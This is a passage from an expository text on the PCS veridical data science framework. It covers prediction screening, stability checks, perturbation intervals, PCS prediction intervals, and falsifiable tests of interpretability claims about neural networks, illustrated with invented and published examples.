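Yu and Kumbier recommend prediction screening, which means discarding models that predict badly before measuring how stable the analyst's target is. Otherwise, the target could look unstable only because some of the models are poor.

### Choosing the error measure, the data and the threshold

Suppose the biologist has fitted five models that predict her gene's activity. Yu and Kumbier write each one as a function $h^{(\lambda)}$ that turns the measurements $x$ into a prediction of the outcome $y$. She picks an error measure $\ell$, computes it on data that she did not use for fitting, and keeps the models whose error falls below a threshold $\tau$:

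$$\Lambda^*=\{\lambda\in\Lambda : \ell(h^{(\lambda)},x,y)<\tau\}$$

An analyst should choose an error measure that reflects the mistakes that matter to her. Suppose she wants to predict whether a gene is on or off, and it is on in 5% of the samples. A model that always answers "off" is right 95% of the time without having learned anything. If she instead calculates the error rates for "on" and "off" samples separately and averages them, the model's error rate is 50%, no better than a coin toss. Yu and Kumbier also suggest using several error measures and concentrating on the models that do well on all of them.

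The held-out samples must be a fair substitute for new data. If the biologist took three samples from each of forty patients and splits them at random, most patients will appear on both sides, and a model can score well by recognising patients. She should hold out whole patients instead, and keep each patient's samples together in cross-validation too. Yu and Kumbier consider cross-validation better for choosing a penalty than for estimating the error, because the errors from the different groups are correlated and their average can vary a lot. They still suggest it for screening when the aim is prediction, which keeps the test data unused until the final report. When the aim is a list of genes, she can screen on the test data.

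Yu and Kumbier mention three ways to set $\tau$: a baseline that the field already accepts, the top $k$ models, or closeness to the best model. The table applies all three to invented errors for the biologist's models. The error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome, so a model that always predicts the average scores about 1.

| Model | Held-out error | Better than a baseline of 0.45 | Two best | Within 10% of the best |
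|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.30 | keep | keep | keep |
| Random forest | 0.31 | keep | keep | keep |
| Neural network | 0.32 | keep | drop | keep |
| Lasso | 0.42 | keep | drop | drop |
| Single decision tree | 0.55 | drop | drop | drop |

The baseline is the only one of the three rules that can reject all five models. The other two make sense only once the best model is known to be good enough, because they always keep at least one model, even if all five are useless. The top-two rule also separates the random forest from the neural network because of a difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise in a small test set.

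A strict threshold can make an interpretation look more stable than it is. The two best models here are both built from decision trees, and tree methods tend to rank variables similarly. If the biologist drops the lasso and the neural network, she loses the models most likely to disagree with the tree-based ones. She should therefore set $\tau$ before seeing any gene lists, then check whether her conclusion changes under a looser threshold.

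### Accurate models with unstable interpretations

If accurate models reliably gave stable interpretations, an analyst who had screened models for accuracy could skip the stability checks. Gan and colleagues, who cite Yu's work on veridical data science, tested whether accurate models do this on tabular data. Their tests of variable importance used 13 data sets for classification and 13 for regression, which ranged from 71 bacterial samples with 4,088 genes to more than 50,000 blog posts. The paper gives its total number of data sets as 25 in one place and 33 in another.

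Gan and colleagues took importance scores from linear models, decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and a small neural network. Some scores came directly from the model, such as the size of a regression coefficient. Others came from methods applied afterwards, such as permutation importance, which shuffles one variable and measures how much worse the predictions become. For the neural network, they added up attributions over the training data. They randomly split each data set 100 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing, refitted the models each time, and compared the ten most important variables by average overlap. This changes the training data only mildly, since any two training sets share about 70% of their members.

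The rankings still often changed. Ridge regression, a relative of the lasso that shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, had an average overlap of 0.806 on a data set of gene activity in tumours. On the DNase data, another genetic data set with more variables than samples, its average overlap was only 0.224. Methods based on random forests were the most stable overall, while Shapley values and the neural network methods were the least stable. The neural network methods may have been less stable partly because the classification networks made only two passes through their training data.

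The gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on top-ten lists was clearest when Gan and colleagues compared methods on the same split. Logistic ridge regression and a linear support vector machine, which both separate classes with a flat boundary, gave the same label to 91.7% of test cases on average, but the average overlap of their top-ten lists was 0.34. For most pairs of classification methods, the overlap was between 0.2 and 0.3, although every pair agreed on more than 70% of labels.

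These percentages and overlaps are on different scales, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. But there is a good reason to expect one. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of test cases must agree on at least 90% of them, whatever variables they use. Accuracy puts no such limit on their rankings. Suppose two genes have identical values in every sample, and a model predicts

$$\hat y=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$$

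Since $x_1=x_2$, the prediction depends only on $b_1+b_2$. Coefficients of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 give the same error on every held-out sample from the same conditions, but they rank the genes differently. Measurements of two real genes are rarely identical, but strong correlation between them has much the same effect.

Gan and colleagues also looked for a general relationship between accuracy and stability. They fitted a line across the methods for each data set, and a line across the data sets for each method. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a significant slope for two classification data sets and two regression data sets. The slope for one of these, the bacterial data, was significant because the neural network methods scored almost zero on both measures. No individual method had a significant slope.

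This is weaker evidence than "no association" suggests. Each line had few points, several importance methods used the same underlying model and so had the same accuracy, and in regression all the lines for individual methods appeared to slope upwards. A modest relationship could have been missed. The individual cases are more persuasive, because an analyst has to judge her own list, not the average over many data sets. On five of the classification data sets, methods with similar accuracy had very different stability. On the wine data, most rankings had an overlap of around 0.9 even though the models predicted only moderately well. An analyst therefore can't judge from a low error whether her list would stay much the same on another split.

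Stability can't replace accuracy. When Gan and colleagues grouped bees by their genetic measurements, one clustering method gave almost the same groups every time, scoring 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But those groups scored only 0.472 on the same scale when compared with the true species.

### Predicting what a network will do

When a claim is about a trained network, the interpretation itself must make predictions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue, without invoking PCS by name, that these should be predictions in the scientific sense, meaning consequences of a theory that an observation could contradict. This differs from the usage in machine learning, where any output of the model is called a prediction.

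In one example, a network that translates English into Spanish must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron is active whenever the network chooses the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men, which would not. Both interpretations fit every training sentence, and more tests on similar sentences would not distinguish them. They lead to different predictions about a male nurse, so a researcher can use sentences like that to choose between them.

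*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network read a string of parentheses and answered true or false. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. The string (()) satisfies both rules. Li and colleagues excluded strings like ))((, which satisfy only the counting rule, from the training data.

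All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on held-out strings like those in training, so all would have passed a strict screen. On 1,000 strings like ))((, some followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few just checked whether the string began with an opening parenthesis.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its attention heads, using only familiar strings. They looked at how much weight each head gave to every position in the string when the network was about to answer. Some heads reliably separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Networks with two or three layers were more likely to follow the nesting rule if they had such a head. One-layer networks had none and never learned the rule. In a second experiment, with 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, another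 attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would use on unfamiliar sentences.

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose heads always favoured the misplaced parentheses got worse at rejecting badly nested strings. But many networks had heads whose preference depended on how the string ended, and those networks got better. The pattern was a good sign that a network followed the rule, even where it interfered with applying the rule. On familiar strings, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

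A successful prediction therefore supports only the claim that produced it. The test supported the claim that networks with this pattern usually follow the nesting rule, but the further claim that the pattern implements the rule failed for many of the networks. Li and colleagues also had the advantage of having built the task and knowing the main candidate rules in advance, which is rare with large models.

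### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Testing a claim about a mechanism requires predicting the effects of interventions, which are changes to a network's internal computation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) lists some common ones: setting a neuron to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units with a simpler one, and patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

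An example in Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* shows how patching can test a hypothesis. Suppose a researcher believes that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, storing the result, and then adding the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, the stored value should be 4 and the answer 9. For 4, 5, 6, the stored value should be 9 and the answer 15. She patches the hidden units that she thinks hold the stored value, copying their activations from the second run into the first. If she is right, the network should now answer 9 + 5 = 14. If it still answers 9, those units probably don't hold the stored value. If it answers 15, they also carry information about the third number.

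She can repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer. If the network answers only yes or no, guessing would be right about half the time, so the score means little without a baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends comparing the effect of removing the proposed components with that of removing the same number of random ones, and checking that the intervention leaves other behaviours unchanged.

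When the output is a number, she can score the size of her errors. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests that statisticians develop a measure of "variance explained" for circuits, by analogy with $R^2$ in regression. One simple version would be

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the network's output after intervention $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the output that the interpretation predicts, and $\bar y$ is the average output. A score of 0 means that she would have done as well by predicting the average every time.

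*AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a much more demanding test. ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its accuracy that the researcher derives from the weights, without running examples. It scores the estimate by its squared error for a given amount of computing, and compares it with running the network on random inputs and counting mistakes. ARC's networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 parameters, a handful of calculations gave the error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of random inputs to estimate. For one with 32 parameters, the explanation did about as well as random sampling. For one with 432 parameters, ARC identified what several neurons compute but could not use this to produce a competitive estimate. Few interpretations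 of large models would come close to passing this test, but it shows that a plausible account of some neurons can leave much of a network's behaviour unexplained.

### The Predict–Intervene–Validate pipeline

Many papers on neural networks skip such tests. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, audited a set of papers and found that most contained no test that could have proved the claim false. Researchers who do run a test can still decide afterwards what counts as success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) therefore recommends fixing numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that researchers cannot quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

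Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, builds this into a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate (PIV):

1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before generating any test data, and tests it blind on networks that she has not examined.
2. **Intervene.** She alters the mechanism directly, for example by editing weights or holding an activation fixed. She includes controls and checks whether larger changes have larger effects.
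3. **Validate.** She tests whether the claim itself holds under new conditions, without readjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried PIV on Elman networks, simple recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time. After each symbol the network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state:

$$h_{t+1}=\tanh(W_{hh}h_t+u_{x_t})$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after $t$ symbols, $W_{hh}$ contains the weights, and $u_{x_t}$ is the contribution of the next symbol. The proposed mechanism involves dimensions of the hidden state that stay steady whatever the input. A related paper, Bugaud's *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, helps explain why this could be useful. Suppose the network has to say whether a string has contained a certain pattern yet. Once the pattern has appeared, the answer stays "yes", so the network will remain correct on strings of any length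 if its hidden state has entered a region that no further symbol can move it out of.

The blind test covered 300 new networks. Its AUROC was 0.97, so a randomly chosen positive case scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 97% of the time. At the cut-off registered in advance, precision was 97.8% and recall was 92.0%. If 150 of the 300 networks had been positive, for instance, the test would have found 138 of them and raised about three false alarms. Editing the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. If those 160 tests were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%.

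Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against the registered thresholds and rejected 13. This is encouraging, because a procedure that approved nearly everything would not be a useful filter. However, the networks are small, and the mechanism is unusually easy to describe mathematically. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* reports results for two more elaborate recurrent designs, where a similar guarantee, calculated from the weights, covered only one of 20 networks of the first design and none of 20 of the second.

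PIV is also meant for claims about a population of networks. A researcher who studies a single large language model can't train 300 fresh copies of it. She can still register her predictions and test them on new prompts and interventions, but the result will apply only to that model.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A serious objection to screening is that a model can predict well by exploiting an accidental pattern in the data. Lee and colleagues discuss a well-known case in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. In popular data sets, models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences. Held-out examples from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a stricter $\tau$ doesn't help and may even favour the models that exploit the shortcut best.

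Even if a shortcut exists, a particular model may not use it, and the accuracy score would be the same either way. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on the one-sentence shortcut.

Yu and Kumbier can accept all of this because they use prediction to filter out models, not to prove an interpretation correct. The analyst interprets only what the accurate models have in common. If some of them rely on a shortcut and others don't, their interpretations may differ, which could reveal the problem. If they all learned the same shortcut from the same data, their interpretations will agree, and she needs data from conditions in which the shortcut fails. Li and colleagues could write strings that met this requirement because they knew both rules. The biologist might use a cell line in which two genes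 whose expression normally rises and falls together no longer do so.

The objection has less force for an auditor, who may be looking for networks that are right for the wrong reasons. If she claims that a network ignores one of the two sentences, she can predict that the answer will stay the same when she swaps that sentence for another.

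## Choosing perturbations and measuring stability

Once the biologist has dropped the models that predict badly, she has to decide what else to change, and by how much. She needs a reason for every change, because her gene list could stay the same under many changes that nobody was worried about and still come out different under one that a colleague would have made.

### What makes a perturbation reasonable

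Yu and Kumbier distinguish the aim of perturbing the data from that of perturbing the model. An analyst perturbs the data to imitate another process that could have produced her data, such as recruiting other patients or cleaning the same measurements by another method. She perturbs the model to see what results an alternative analysis of the same data would have given.

She can build her list by asking, at each step of the analysis, what else a competent colleague might have done. The table gives some common changes.

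| Change | Reason to include it | When it is the wrong change |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap the observations | The study could have drawn a different sample | The observations depend on each other, as with several samples per patient or successive moments in time |
| Clean the data differently | The documentation allows more than one reading | The new version contradicts what is known about how the data arose |
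| Use another type of model | It predicts about as well, and theory doesn't favour either | It predicts badly, or its results can't be put on the same scale |
| Train with a new seed | The seed has no connection with the question | The claim is about one particular trained network |
| Rephrase the prompt | The new wording asks for the same thing | The new wording changes the right answer or hints at it |

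Dependent observations can be resampled in groups. The biologist can draw whole patients instead of single samples, and for measurements over time, Yu and Kumbier suggest drawing blocks of neighbouring time points.

The records of children's head injuries in Rewolinski and Yu's case study show why an analyst has to know how her data were collected. In these records, the code 92 means "not applicable". A child with no injury above the collarbone should have a 92 in each of the six boxes for the injury's location. A blank in one of these boxes is more likely to be a mistake by someone in a busy emergency department. An analyst can reasonably fill in the blanks in several ways. But if she also treats the 92s as missing and fills them in, the data may show facial injuries for children who had none, so that version should not be included in a stability check.

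Rewolinski and Yu advise that analysts who use a language model should reword the prompt without changing its message and check whether the answer changes. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" could become "Name Australia's capital city", but not "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", which suggests an answer.

The analyst also has to justify the size of a change. If the biologist removes one sample out of 120, almost any gene list will look stable. A bootstrap sample is a much harder test because it leaves out about 37% of the observations on average. It is the right test if she could easily have recruited a different 120 patients.

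The list of possible perturbations can grow very long. In slides from 2025, Yu includes the colours, fonts and point sizes of exploratory plots, which can affect the patterns an analyst notices. An analyst can't vary everything, so she should start with the choices she found hardest to make.

### From screening to a perturbation interval

Yu and Kumbier give the example of a model that predicts a 10% return on an investment. An investor would treat that figure very differently if similar investments had returned between 8% and 12% than if they had returned between −20% and 40%. A traditional confidence interval gives a range, but only for the variation between samples under an assumed probability model. A perturbation interval is meant to include the effect of the analyst's own choices as well. The procedure has four steps:

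1. The analyst turns her question into a specific problem. She writes down the outcome to predict, the target, the perturbations, the error measure and the stability measure, with a reason for each.
2. She fits the models and drops those whose held-out error is not below $\tau$.
3. She computes the target for every remaining model on every perturbed version of the data.
4. She reports how the target varies, for example with two percentiles or a plot.

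If she uses a single method and only bootstraps the data, the result is an ordinary bootstrap confidence interval. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value in 90% of repeated studies, provided its assumptions hold. Once she adds other perturbations, the resulting perturbation interval has no such success rate, because a list of reasonable cleaning methods isn't a random sample. Yu and Kumbier say that its reliability depends on whether the perturbations cover the full range of appropriate choices. They have worked out the procedure only for a single formulation of the question, so if the biologist could study either DNA binding or gene activity, she has to go through the steps for each and compare the conclusions herself.

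The third step produces many results, which the analyst can combine in one of two ways. The first is to pool them. When the results are lists of variables, Yu and Kumbier score each variable by how often it is selected across all combinations of a surviving model and a bootstrap sample. The second is to require each variable to be stable under every perturbation separately, which gives fewer false discoveries but misses more real effects.

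### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the biologist fits four models, with held-out errors of 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.31. She has set $\tau$ at 0.15, so she keeps the first three. She refits each of them on 100 bootstrap samples and counts how often it selects each of three genes, A, B and C. These numbers are invented.

| | Held-out error | Runs selecting A | Runs selecting B | Runs selecting C |
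|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.12 | 92 | 95 | 99 |
| Model 2 | 0.13 | 88 | 20 | 98 |
| Model 3 | 0.14 | 90 | 15 | 52 |
| Pooled score | | 90% | 43% | 83% |
| Lowest score for any model | | 88% | 15% | 52% |

If she had resampled only Model 1, the most accurate model, she would have ranked B above A, because it selected B in 95 of 100 resamples and A in 92. A gap that small could easily be chance, but she would still have considered B at least as well supported as A. B is less well supported, because two other models that predict almost as well rarely select it.

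The pooled 43% doesn't describe any of the three models, so she should report the separate counts too. She can't tell from the counts why the models disagree. Model 1 may be able to represent an effect of B that the others can't, or the others may be selecting a gene that is strongly correlated with B. She can check their lists for such a gene.

The two ways of combining results differ on gene C. With a cut-off of 80%, C passes on the pooled score but fails if the biologist requires 80% from every model. Yu and Kumbier leave this decision to the analyst, who should explain it. In the slides, Yu recommends taking the union of the results early in a project and the intersection, a weighted average or a majority vote later on. This makes sense if mistakes become more serious as the project goes on. The biologist loses little by including C among 200 genes for a cheap first screen, but she may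 want to start with A if each gene will take months of lab work.

Pooled scores also depend on how many similar models she includes. If she adds two slight variants of Model 1, and each also selects B 95 times, B's pooled score rises from 43% to 64%, although she has learned almost nothing new. Requiring stability under every model avoids this problem, but then one odd model is enough to rule out a real effect.

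### Simulations with a known answer

Yu and Kumbier tested the pooled score in simulations where they knew which variables mattered. They started from real measurements of where 23 proteins bind along 7,809 segments of the fruit fly genome. Adding the products of all pairs of measurements gave them 630 variables. To create an artificial outcome, they summed 25 variables chosen at random and added noise.

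They did this in six settings. Four used different kinds of noise: normal, heavy-tailed, correlated within blocks, and larger for some observations than others. In the fifth, they removed 12 of the 25 true variables before fitting, to mimic unmeasured variables. In the sixth, the outcome depended on whether both variables in a pair exceeded certain thresholds, so the linear model was wrong. For each simulated data set, they used the ten most accurate lasso penalties and 100 bootstrap samples, which gave 1,000 selections for each half of the data. They then averaged the scores from the two halves.

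They compared the resulting ranking with rankings by p-value from two established methods. One applies standard large-sample theory to the variables that the lasso selected. The other, selective inference, corrects for using the same data to select those variables. They judged each ranking by its ROC curve, which shows how many true variables it finds for a given number of false ones. PCS did well in all six settings. Its advantage was largest when there were fewer observations than variables, when the noise was uneven and when the model was wrong. In those settings, the other methods missed many of the true variables altogether.

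This is good evidence that the score ranks variables sensibly, including when the usual assumptions fail. But ROC curves depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't show whether a variable with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being real. All ten models were lassos with different penalties, so the simulations didn't test disagreement between different types of model, which caused the trouble with gene B. Yu and Kumbier also did not compare their score with Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection, which they describe as similar but without the screening, so the simulations don't show how much the screening contributed.

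### One set of records, many cleaned versions

The case study with the Berkeley students tests whether cleaning belongs on the list. In Rewolinski and Yu's first comparison, which used a published rule for brain scans, cleaning mattered more than resampling, though partly because of a few outlying students.

Some of the students' choices were difficult. For example, doctors score a patient's consciousness on the Glasgow Coma Scale by adding three subscores, but in some records the total didn't match the sum. A student could trust the total, trust the subscores or drop the child from the data. Students also differed widely in which variables they kept, and some kept fewer than 20% of them. The published rule uses only a few variables, which all 19 students had kept, so the first comparison couldn't detect the effect of those differences.

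In a second comparison, Rewolinski and Yu therefore fitted a new logistic regression to 70% of each student's data and tested it on the rest. The model recommended a scan if the predicted risk of a serious injury was above 1 in 313, an estimate of the risk that a head scan will eventually give a child cancer. For 14 of the 19 students, the interquartile range of the missed-injury rates (the spread of the middle half) was greater across students than across bootstrap samples. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison because a few extreme students have little effect on an interquartile range.

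An earlier exercise gave a similar result. According to Yu's slides, three groups of students cleaned the head-injury records in 2021, each with advice from its own doctor. Sensitivity (the share of serious injuries detected) varied by about 10%, similar to the variation from bootstrapping.

The students' error rates are hard to compare directly because some students dropped many patients, so the rates describe partly different groups of children. In *Producing the Final Prediction Results*, a chapter of their textbook, Yu and Barter recommend comparing performance only on the observations that all versions of the data share. Rewolinski and Yu instead used each student's data as the student had left them. Their comparison shows how much a published error rate can depend on who cleaned the data, but some of the variation may come from which children remained rather than from how the rule classifies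 a given child.

### PCS prediction intervals

Later work has concentrated on predictions, where the analyst can eventually check her interval against what happened. Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, developed a method for this, where UQ stands for uncertainty quantification. They screen the candidate algorithms, refit the best on many bootstrap samples and take a low and a high quantile of the resulting predictions. That range reflects only how much the models disagree. Real outcomes are noisier, so the range is usually too narrow, and the method stretches it around the median:

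$$\big[\,m-\hat\gamma\,(m-l),\;\; m+\hat\gamma\,(u-m)\,\big]$$

Here $m$ is the median prediction, and $l$ and $u$ are the low and high quantiles. Agarwal and colleagues choose the factor $\hat\gamma$ so that the intervals contain the desired share of known outcomes, usually 90%. To avoid testing a model on its own training data, they predict each observation using only the models whose bootstrap samples left it out. Suppose the models' median price for a house is \$200,000, with quantiles of \$190,000 and \$215,000. If $\hat\gamma$ is 2, the interval becomes \$180,000 to \$230,000. The interval is wider for houses on which the models disagree more.

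The main alternative is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, an analyst fits a model on half the data, measures its errors on the other half, and adds the same margin to both sides of every prediction. This guarantees the desired coverage on average if the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning their order carries no information. Agarwal and colleagues compared the two approaches on 17 public data sets with 768 to 53,940 observations, aiming for 90% coverage.

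The average coverage of the PCS intervals was between 90.2% and 92.0% on every data set. The intervals were 10–20% narrower than those from split conformal prediction and from a version that adjusts the margin to each case, but only 5% narrower than those from a conformal method that also uses the bootstrap. Agarwal and colleagues chose the algorithms for the competing methods by looking at the test results, which gave those methods an advantage. But each competing method had to use the same algorithm on all 17 data sets, while PCS could choose one for each data set, and this may explain part of the difference.

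The clearest benefit was for subgroups. Intervals can cover 90% of all houses but too few of the large ones. On the Miami housing data, adding a fixed margin to the PCS intervals left coverage below the target for houses above 2,850 square feet. Stretching the intervals instead corrected this. Even with stretching, the PCS intervals covered slightly too few cases at high temperatures in data from a power plant.

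Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, combined the PCS intervals with a separate estimate of the noise in the outcome. Their interval extends from the prediction by

$$\gamma_1\times\text{noise}(x)+\gamma_2\times\text{model disagreement}(x)$$

on each side, and they choose both factors from the data. Across 17 data sets, with a target of 95%, PCS intervals were on average 17.5% wider than theirs. Intervals based only on noise around the PCS prediction were just 3% wider, so on average the disagreement between models added little on these data sets.

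It mattered more when data were scarce. Azizi and colleagues also predicted house prices in Ames, Iowa, this time varying the data cleaning as well as the models. The target was 90%. Quantile regression is the method based on noise alone.

| Variables used | Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | PCS | 87% | \$107,880 |
| 2 | Quantile regression | 90% | \$104,741 |
| 2 | CLEAR | 89% | \$95,177 |
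| All 80 | PCS | 89% | \$57,594 |
| All 80 | Quantile regression | 88% | \$62,398 |
| All 80 | CLEAR | 88% | \$55,910 |

Noise accounted for nearly all of the CLEAR interval with only two variables, while model disagreement did with all the variables but only a fifth of the training data. Most of the intervals in the table had slightly less than 90% coverage, and the results come from a single data set, so the small differences in coverage are weak evidence.

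These results support PCS intervals for predictions much more than they support perturbation intervals for interpretations. An analyst can choose $\hat\gamma$ because she knows the prices of the houses, but the biologist has no list of true genes with which to calibrate her scores. In the main experiments, Agarwal and colleagues also kept only the best algorithm for each data set and left out cleaning choices, so they mostly tested the effect of resampling. They kept one algorithm because this gave the narrowest intervals that still reached the target, which is sensible for prediction. But in the invented example above, keeping only the best model made gene B look reliable.

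### How many runs a check needs

The number of fits is the number of cleaned data sets times the number of models times the number of resamples. For the Ames house prices, Yu and Barter considered seven cleaning choices, such as whether to take the logarithm of the price and how to fill in missing categories. Each had two or three options, and together they produced 336 versions of the data. Fitting six algorithms to each version took 2,016 fits. Drawing 100 bootstrap samples of each version would have raised the total to 201,600. That many fits would take 56 hours at one second each, or 23 years for a network that needs an hour to train.

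Changing one choice at a time and leaving the rest at their defaults saves time, but it can mislead. In the Ames results, a random forest predicted best with the default cleaning. Across all 2,016 fits, however, none of the ten best was a random forest, and all ten used the square root or logarithm of the price. An analyst who compared algorithms only on the default data would have picked the wrong one. Yu and Barter found much less variation in a second project, which predicted whether visitors to an online shop would buy something. The ten best of the 48 fits were almost equally accurate whatever the cleaning choices. Nobody could have known this without trying the combinations, but a random sample of them may be enough. If an analyst runs 200 combinations chosen at random, she can estimate the share that support her conclusion to within about seven percentage points.

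Resamples are usually the first thing to cut. If a model selects a variable in a share $p$ of all possible resamples, the estimate from $B$ resamples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}$$

which is at most 5 percentage points for 100 resamples and 10 for 25. The difference between 95% and 20% for gene B would be obvious with either number. If the biologist can afford only 75 runs, three models with 25 resamples each will tell her more than one model with 75. For prediction intervals, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap samples but found that the results settled after about 100. They also tried replacing each bootstrap sample with a random half of the data, which cut training time by about a quarter at best.

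For deep networks, even 100 retrainings may be too many. Agarwal and colleagues tested two shortcuts on image classifiers. Both make many altered copies of one trained network, either by switching off units at random or by adding random noise to the weights. On a data set with 100 kinds of object, each method returned a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Smaller sets are more useful. Full retraining took 350 minutes and gave sets of 3.7 labels on average. The shortcuts took 3 or 4 minutes and gave 4.2 to 4.4 labels, while the best conformal method gave 6.5.

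The shortcuts are therefore worth using for prediction, but all the altered copies come from the same trained network. When an interpretation is about networks trained in a certain way, the copies can't replace networks trained from new seeds, even if the researcher can train only five.

Simulations can help the analyst decide how to use a limited number of runs. She keeps the real measurements, invents an outcome whose causes she knows, as Yu and Kumbier did with the fly data, and finds out how many runs her check needs to recover those causes. Agarwal and colleagues chose their numbers of algorithms and resamples using simulations and five pilot data sets, which they left out of the final comparison. Yu and Kumbier regard such simulations as a best effort to imitate a complex process, so the analyst's knowledge of that process limits how useful they are. If she still can't run the full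 check, Yu and Kumbier ask her to record what she left out, why, and how it might affect her conclusion.

The analyst's time is also limited. Rewolinski and Yu suggest using language models to draft the code for alternative cleaned data sets, as long as the analyst checks it. *VDSAgents* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that carries out a whole analysis following PCS. The system did better overall than two other automated systems on nine data sets, in tests using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. Automated coding makes it easier to run many perturbations, but someone still has to decide which ones are reasonable.

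The problem of cost is most severe for foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. Alaa and Yu (2024), in *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, point out that a hospital usually can't afford to retrain such a model and often can't see its weights or training data. They propose that developers vary their own choices as far as their budgets allow, and document the effects along with the training data, preprocessing and settings. Hospitals would report how much the output changes with the wording of the prompt. Where a direct test isn't possible, a well-tested medical simulation could be used instead.

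The division is sensible, but Alaa and Yu recommend it without having tested it. The hospital would have to trust the developer's account of the most expensive checks. Developers also keep updating their models, so a hospital's tests of one version may not apply to the next. Alaa and Yu recommend publicly funded computing for hospitals and continued testing by outside researchers, which would make hospitals less dependent on developers.

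### Are the choices too subjective?

Two honest analysts can choose different perturbations and reach different verdicts on the same result. Yu and Kumbier raise this objection themselves and agree that the choice is subjective, but they argue that traditional statistics has the same problem. A confidence interval depends on a probability model that somebody chose, and it has little objective meaning if nobody has justified that model. Under PCS, the analyst should state her choices and defend them in the publication and its documentation, so that reviewers and other experts can dispute them. In time, a field may agree on which perturbations suit which kind of data.

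The comparison with traditional statistics is fair, and a written list is easier to criticise than an unstated assumption. But documentation covers only the choices an analyst knows she made, and the teams in Breznau and colleagues' immigration study hardly noticed many of theirs. An analyst can also leave out the one perturbation that would overturn her conclusion, and a reviewer with the same training may not notice the omission. Even with a complete list, the meaning of a pooled score is unclear, because near-copies of one model can raise it by 20 points.

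The reply therefore justifies using PCS, but not taking its numbers at face value. An analyst can make them more trustworthy by fixing her list of perturbations before she sees any results, and by publishing code that lets a critic add a perturbation and rerun the check. She can also ask a few colleagues to clean the data independently, as the Berkeley students did, because they will make choices she would never have thought to list. She can report the worst case as well as the average. Beau Coker, Cynthia Rudin and Gary King proposed something similar in 2018 called "hacking intervals", which give the full range a result could take if someone searched a set of allowed analyses for the most extreme answers.

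Most of the evidence so far comes from Yu and her collaborators. In 2020 Yu and Kumbier asked for more testing in practice, "especially by other researchers".

The same objection applies to multiverse analysis, which reruns a study on every reasonable version of the cleaned data. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel proposed the method for psychology in 2016. A PCS check treats data cleaning in nearly the same way, but it also varies the models, the samples and sometimes the question, and it removes models that predict badly before comparing results.

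The screening helps when many of the possible analyses are poor, but less so when the question is about the size of an effect. In the immigration study, a model could predict people's attitudes to social policy very well from their age and income and still estimate the effect of immigration badly. Dropping the models that predict less accurately could then remove the better estimates.

Both methods also depend on the analyst thinking of the right alternatives at the start. Gelman's 2024 blog post *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* describes how statisticians often realise partway through a problem that they were thinking about it wrongly, sometimes several times in a couple of hours. When that happens, the analyst has to revise the list of alternatives and run the check again.

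## Comparing a finding with controls

Suppose the researcher studying the cats-and-dogs classifier makes her heat maps with an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Ears stand out in her maps because they have sharp outlines. They stand out equally well for every seed and architecture because an edge detector doesn't use the network. Her result is perfectly stable, but she can't learn anything about the network from it.

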